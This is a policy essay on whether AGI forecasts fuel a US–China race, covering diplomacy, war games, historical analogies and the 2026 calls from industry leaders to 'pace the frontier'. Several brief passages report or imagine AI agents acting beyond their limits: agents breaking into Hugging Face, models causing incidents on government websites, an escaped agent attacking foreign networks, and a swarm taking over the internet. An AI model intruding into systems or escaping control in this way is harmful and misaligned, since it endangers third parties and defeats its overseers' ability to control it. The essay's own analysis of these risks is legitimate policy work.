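Chinese reactions to the American proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project" are harder to find. No known Chinese policy cites it. The best evidence of how American race talk in general is received in China is an anecdote from Samm Sacks. She was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

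This is one remark at one meeting, but it suggests how a race could start without an order from Xi. If American officials say they intend to dominate, Chinese advisers look naive for recommending caution and prudent for recommending speed. Chinese security officials had already become more wary. Earlier in 2025, the authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States.

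### Is China racing to AGI?

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to build AGI. Most influential advisers to China's government doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The two researchers saw no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment. They also pointed to steps on safety, including a new Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

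Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

| Evidence | Why it might suggest a race to AGI | Why it might not |
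|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi | They treat AI as a strategic contest | They set no goal of reaching AGI first |
| State finance | The sums are very large | The money supports the whole industry |
| Company statements | Several leading firms want AGI | Most have far less money than American rivals |
| Model quality | Chinese models are close behind | A country can catch up by copying and efficient design |
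| Open models | They win users and influence abroad | They give rivals what a racer would hide |
| Computing power | China is building its own chips | The state has not gathered its chips into one project |

The last two rows are the most informative, because they concern actions that would be hard to fake. China's government has encouraged companies to publish models that anyone can download. It would be foolish to let its best laboratories do this if it expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance. However, a country that is behind may gain from openness until it catches up, and then stop publishing. The lack of a central computing project is also good evidence that China is not racing, since Transformer notes that any serious state-led attempt to build AGI would need one.

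The writers who deny that China is racing, however, are not very independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China and the paper behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. Much of the evidence they cite about China also dates from 2025 or early 2026, before Mythos showed what a leading American model could do to computer networks. Chinese leaders may have changed their minds since then. They could also have started a secret programme, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, although huge data centres are harder to hide than laboratories.

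### Can talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned early that talk of an AI race could start one, because people who believe they are in a race may start racing. They argued that even without a real race, such talk can make careful discussion harder and each side more suspicious. A real race, they warned, would encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of war. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that promoted cooperation. But they thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead.

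Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the argument in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes his central claim that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Almost all its promoters were in the West, and many stood to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He wrote that the real race to AGI was mostly between American companies, but he still thought the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

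The two papers are hard to reconcile. If race talk creates races, eight years of it should have had some effect on China by 2025, yet Ó hÉigeartaigh found that China was still not racing to AGI. The effect may be weak, or Chinese leaders may have ignored the talk because they did not believe AGI was close. If they ignored it for that reason, it could start to influence them very quickly once they changed their minds. This second possibility is more worrying for people who publish short timelines, because convincing everyone that AGI is near would remove China's reason for ignoring the talk.

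Race talk has clearly affected American policy, where its influence is easier to trace. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that the comparison with the Cold War comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as vital to national security. Critics reply that the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests.

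### Would the two countries compete anyway?

China and the United States would almost certainly be racing to develop AI even without warnings of imminent AGI. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, and added another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The United States restricted sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 because of concerns about national security and sanctions, not AGI. Both countries want to profit from selling AI abroad and to equip their armed forces with it.

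Countries can compete for AI markets without racing to AGI, though, and the two goals can favour different choices. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Chinese models launched around one recent Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the price. It argues that when good models are so cheap, countries gain more from using AI well than from building the best model. On this view, a country that finishes a few months behind loses little, so its government has less reason to race than one that expects AGI to give the winner permanent dominance.

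AGI warnings did not create the rivalry, but they could increase its danger by making it seem worse to come second. Without the warnings, the United States would probably still have restricted some Chinese technology in 2022, though perhaps less severely.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China also began to discuss the dangers of AI. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the proposed warning system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the wider economic talks "candid, in-depth and constructive".

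Xi visited Washington that week. Afterwards the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Nobody explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

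Bessent said in November that the U.S.-China AI dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

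| What leaders or officials announced | Where it appeared | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | What it could decide |
| A channel for incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | What counts as an incident, and who must report what |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's remarks | What the guardrails are |
| AI "always under human control" (November) | China's account of the meeting | What this requires of either country |
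| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's remarks | Whether China describes the agreement in the same way |

None of this requires the United States or China to slow down. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, and both kept building missiles. A similar channel between Washington and Beijing could still prevent a disaster if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, and Beijing mistook the attack for an act of war.

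The talks also weaken the idea that frightening news about AI must push rivals apart. The governments involved distrusted each other and were competing over AI, but they found something to discuss. The talks followed a summer of incidents as well as warnings, so it is hard to say which prompted them.

### Europe's fear of dependence

The European Union is trying to build more of its own computing capacity. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it planned seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

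European leaders mostly justify their AI policies by pointing to Europe's weak economy and its reliance on foreign technology. Abiri notes that the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 emphasised competitiveness. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an Austrian study produced with the country's defence ministry, is concerned with "managed dependency" and control over the supply of chips.

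Short timelines have reached at least one leader outside the United States. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. She used this forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, and did not propose trying to reach AGI before anyone else. Europe has much less computing power than the United States, and would probably want more of it even if AGI were decades away.

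### What happens when people play out a race

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began holding planning meetings on the possible arrival of AGI. Sullivan told TIME that officials role-played the American and Chinese sides in the White House Situation Room. The details are classified, and he would not say how the role-plays ended. The exercises show that senior officials were thinking about a race to AGI before most of the public had heard of ChatGPT.

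In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. TIME watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play it in Paris. The American team cut off all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In the turn when human-level AI was within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

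One game proves little, but *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. The researchers found that races were destabilising and cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements but often had trouble making them hold.

These results partly reflect the rules. The game's designers believe that very powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years and be dangerous, and they built those beliefs into the game. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, told TIME that he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong. Players also risk nothing by racing, whereas a real president could lose an election or a war.

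The games' main weakness as evidence about AGI warnings is that every group plays in a world where AI advances quickly. A better experiment would tell some groups that AGI was two years away and others that it was twenty, keep everything else the same, and compare how many in each set raced. Until someone does this, the games can show that people who already expect AGI soon often race, but not that the expectation caused them to race.

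## Should people who expect AGI soon say so in public?

Someone who expects AGI within a few years could say so openly, tell only governments, warn about AGI itself without naming a rival country, or say very little. Each option might keep a warning from leading to a race, but at a different stage.

| Policy | How it might prevent a race | Public consent | Accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
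| Say it plainly in public | Voters, courts and lawmakers can resist emergency control or a rush | People can debate the response | Anyone can check the forecast, but many will remember only the date | Suffers if the date passes and nothing happens |
| Tell governments privately | The rival may not hear the warning, so has nothing to answer | Officials decide without the public | Officials may see secret evidence, but few critics can correct it | Good with officials, poor with the public after a leak |
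| Name the machine as the danger and propose restraint | Officials are less likely to focus on a rival | People can debate the proposal too | Suffers if the forecaster hides a real worry about a rival | The proposal may look self-interested |
| Say little | Officials may never come to believe that AGI is near | People cannot consent to what they do not know | Nobody can test an unpublished forecast | Suffers badly if people discover the silence |

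### Saying it plainly

The best argument for speaking openly is that AGI would affect everyone, so everyone should have a chance to influence what governments do about it. Openness also improves forecasts. The AI Futures Project had published its model's predictions, so it had to admit in November that the model had failed.

Public warnings that AGI is near are usually meant to convince officials, so they don't stop officials from believing it. They help later, because a government finds it harder to take over an industry or cut corners on safety when people are watching. The 1990s dispute over encryption supports this, since companies and researchers defeated government controls on encryption largely by arguing in public.

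But a plain forecast contains no advice, so officials have to work out what to do. People who want a race will keep publishing whether or not cautious forecasters do. Aschenbrenner's essay would have been at least as influential if everyone who disagreed with it had kept quiet.

### Telling governments privately

An employee of an AI company may have evidence that would be dangerous to publish. The employee can warn the right officials privately without alarming a foreign government or the markets, and can go to a testing body instead of a defence agency. The AI companies' reports on cryptography gave the NSA some months to prepare before the public heard about them.

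The historical cases should make people wary of warning governments only in private. Einstein's letter, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and Ovchinnikov's appeal to the Soviet leadership were all private, and a secret weapons programme followed each of them. All three were requests for government work on the technology, so secrecy was not the main cause, but it kept out people who might have objected. Secrecy also makes bad information harder to challenge. When OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", no outside expert on China was there to ask for evidence.

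Private warnings also depend on who is allowed to give them, because if only executives can brief officials, the government will hear the executives' version. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes an earlier letter in which current and former staff complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies.

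### Naming the machine and proposing restraint

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, follows this policy in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He asks Britain to treat superintelligence itself as an "unprecedented security threat". He argues that, unlike a nuclear weapon, it could copy itself and resist being switched off. He proposes that Britain ban its development at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere, since no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

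This policy could lower the risk of a race as much as silence would, without making restraint less likely. The earlier illustration used invented numbers, with a 70% chance for each of the four steps from warning to race, so a race followed 24% of the time. Suppose that officials who believe the warning also have a 20% chance of choosing restraint, for an overall chance of 14%. Silence that halves the chance of belief lowers the risk of a race to 12%, but it also lowers the chance of restraint to 7%. A warning that halves the chance of officials focusing on a rival also lowers the risk of a race to 12%, and the chance of restraint stays at 14% or rises.

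Forecasters may not be able to influence officials much. Vice-President Vance read *AI 2027*, which presents uncontrolled AI as a danger to everyone, and still worried about China. A proposal for restraint in one country also needs to address what other countries will do, because people will ask. The think tank IFP offered one answer in 2026 when it recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

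Some forecasters sincerely fear a rival, and they could not leave it out of their warnings without hiding part of what they believe. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company also endorses warnings that mention no rival. An official who reads both the essay and those warnings can choose whichever supports the policy they already prefer.

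### Saying little

People who expect AGI soon have some good reasons not to say so in public. Al-Zawahiri's memo shows that a public warning can draw an enemy's attention to a weapon. In AI, most influential advisers to China's government reportedly doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent, which may be one reason China was not racing to build it. A forecaster who convinced them that it was could do a lot of harm. Someone who is unsure when AGI will arrive and has no useful advice to offer might reasonably not publish a date.

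Silence would be very hard to maintain as a general policy, though. Szilard's attempt to keep fission research quiet failed when one team refused to cooperate, and far more people now work on AI. AI companies also have to tell investors what they expect to build. Even complete silence about timelines would not have hidden Mythos, whose hacking abilities influenced the US government more than any forecast had.

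Officials also resent finding out late. Amodei attended the September gathering at the White House without disclosing that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents involving government websites. The company told the government on October 8 and published an account the next day. An official complained to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that "they were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House once it completed its reviews. The complaint was about incidents, but officials would probably react similarly if they learned that a company had concealed its AGI forecast.

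### The ozone hole and nuclear winter

Sears counted the ozone hole and nuclear winter among the few cases in which great powers at least partly agreed to act against a danger to humanity. Scientists warned publicly about both.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss, and manufacturers dismissed the theory as speculation. Rowland called for a ban anyway, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, though other uses continued.

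The decisive evidence came in 1985, when British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in CFCs, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the loss. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to help poorer countries pay for the change.

Self-interest made agreement on limiting CFCs much easier. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country joined, controls would cost the US about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the two-state game, a country with such payoffs holds back whatever its rival does.

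Nuclear winter is a closer analogy to AGI because it involved military rivals. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause freezing temperatures far from any target. Sagan announced the findings in *Parade*, a popular Sunday magazine, before the scientific paper appeared. Soviet scientists ran their own models and reached similar conclusions. If these conclusions were right, a country that launched a successful surprise attack could still starve.

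President Reagan mentioned the danger of nuclear winter in a 1985 interview, and Gorbachev later said the research on it had encouraged him to act. The two leaders agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, so it is hard to say how much the warning mattered. The Pentagon, however, told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for missile defence.

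Sagan also lost some credibility because of the warning. In 1986 other climate scientists estimated that the cooling would be much milder, and in 1991 Kuwait's burning oil wells did not have the widespread effects that Sagan had thought possible.

| | Ozone | Nuclear winter | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence governments could check | Measurements of ozone | Models that both sides ran | Tests and incidents, but no agreed measure of how close AGI is |
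| What a country might gain by going ahead alone | Slightly cheaper products | Very little, if the attacker also starved | Possibly lasting dominance |
| Alternatives | Other chemicals | Deterrence with fewer weapons | Less capable AI, which offers only some of the benefits |
| Who had to agree | A few large manufacturers and many governments | Two superpowers | A few companies and at least two governments |

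AGI warnings share some of these advantages. Few companies can build the most advanced systems, and several of their leaders have asked for common limits, as DuPont did. The Hugging Face attack also gave officials an actual incident to consider as well as forecasts, although it did little damage.

Forecasters who say that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others give officials a reason to race. Ozone scientists gave them no such reason, because nobody expected to dominate other countries by making more refrigerants. The prospect of nuclear winter made victory in a nuclear war look worthless. Browne's warning avoids encouraging a race by claiming that nobody could control superintelligence, including the country that built it.

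### What experiments show about framing

Few experiments test how different warnings about AI affect support for a race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the most relevant one, an American survey experiment from 2018. Some participants read a nationalist message about competing with China, others read about the dangers of an arms race or about humanity's common interest, and a control group read none of these. Researchers then asked all participants whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

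Only the message about the dangers of an arms race had much effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. The message about common humanity had little effect, as did the nationalist message, perhaps because many Americans already agreed with the latter. These results modestly support warning people about the race itself. But the experiment took place four years before ChatGPT and measured ordinary people's opinions just after they had read a short text. It also did not test the effect of giving people different dates for AGI.

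Survey results are more mixed. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, people who considered AI riskier were more likely to prefer safety to innovation. Yet *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people who call AI risky may simply mean that it is important.

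These findings are compatible, since someone can want strict rules for companies and powerful AI for the army. In June 2026 the US government did much the same, restricting a commercial model within days of telling the armed forces to adopt AI faster. But neither survey shows that warnings caused anyone's views, because people who already worry about national security may be more likely to see new technologies as risky.

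American poll results also depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans in July considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority of voters, when asked to choose in April, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many people evidently want the United States to win, but not at the expense of safety.

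The countries that matter most to a race, the United States and China, may be the hardest to persuade to cooperate. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

An experiment on officials would be more useful than any of these. Researchers could give officials briefings that differ only in the forecast date, whether they mention China, and whether they include a proposal for inspections, then ask which policies the officials would support.

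### The warnings of 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter warned that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that automation. More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter.

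The letter is a good example of a warning that names AI itself as the danger and proposes restraint. It gave a short timeline, identified no enemy and asked for international tools. It also asked for very little. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network explained that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the ability to arrange a pause later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted a neutral body that could check whether every company had slowed down, because a company that did so alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors.

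The incident seems to have changed some minds. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Public alarm grew in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated September 12, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements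 with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, whereas an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, even a correct warning can come too early to be useful. That view conflicts with the lesson some scholars draw from nuclear weapons, that people should act before governments come to depend on a technology.

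Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the general direction. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". On September 29 the companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

By October the warnings were annoying people in both parties. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Curi reports that even officials who favour AI wanted the industry's leaders to talk less, because they switched so often between promising prosperity and predicting disaster. Anthropic added to the distrust by proposing a safety bill and then retreating from parts of it.

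The company heads tried again on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI could improve itself. Under one proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

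VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the new proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

So far the warnings have led to neither the restraint their authors wanted nor the government crash programme that critics feared, but a few months is too short to rule out either.

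The authors also kept bringing up the rival. Amodei rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted to keep controls on chip exports to China while negotiating with it. He may be right that democracies need to negotiate from a lead. But an official could use his reason for rejecting a pause to reject the slowdown too.

### Do the warnings invite a takeover or serve the companies?

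In June 2026 Sacks said that AI companies that compare their technology to nuclear weapons are inviting the government to nationalise them. This is close to the claim that AGI warnings lead to emergency control, though Sacks rejected the warnings. His argument has some logic, because no government lets a private company own nuclear weapons. Ackerman used nearly the same comparison to argue for nationalisation. But Ackerman does not set government policy, and the officials who restricted Anthropic's models that month were worried about hacking.

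By November, Sacks was accusing Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can afford audits and evaluators, while businesses that make small, specialised models cannot. The two criticisms are in tension, since a company that wants to protect its profits is unlikely to invite the state to seize it. Both could still be true if the companies want mild regulation and misjudge how officials will react to frightening language.

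The charge of capture is worth taking seriously, but its strength depends on which companies a law would cover. A law limited to the most advanced models would spare most small developers. Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, particularly when anyone can download and modify them, but extending the rules to those models would strengthen Sacks's objection.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, so a slowdown could help it stay ahead. This is an argument for elected governments to write the rules. Amodei had long supported regulation too, and his September essay asked governments to make other leading companies let in outside evaluators.

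Other critics think existential warnings do harm by changing what counts as safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast AI with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr thought that experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones were acceptable. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced such limits with vague standards of their own, and that talk of extinction and an arms race with China then makes it easier to put unreliable AI into weapons and military planning.

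Their argument is right that nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of risk for AI, but it is less convincing about the cause. The Trump administration's directive on military AI justified faster adoption by pointing to adversaries, not extinction. Anthropic, which warns about catastrophe more than most companies, lost its Pentagon business because it refused to drop limits on military use. Yet CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that the company had placed about six engineers at the NSA to help with offensive cyber operations.

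*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* adds that investors and technologists can use existential risk to present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty. If AGI will decide humanity's future, building it first can look responsible. Tan's model of a race predicts that anyone who thinks their own AGI would be safer than a rival's will also be tempted to build it first. *Deep Hype* relies on public statements, though, which cannot show whether the speakers were sincere.

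Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but they remained just as worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Congress has limited time, however, so talk of extinction could still distract it from those problems.

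Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He replies that the company has given up revenue and some of its lead for safety, and it has already let in outside evaluators and delayed training its next model by six weeks. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though a six-week delay is small for a company that is ahead. In his September essay, he also promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, which is what Karpf would expect the leading company to want. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs, which would be a harder test of sincerity.
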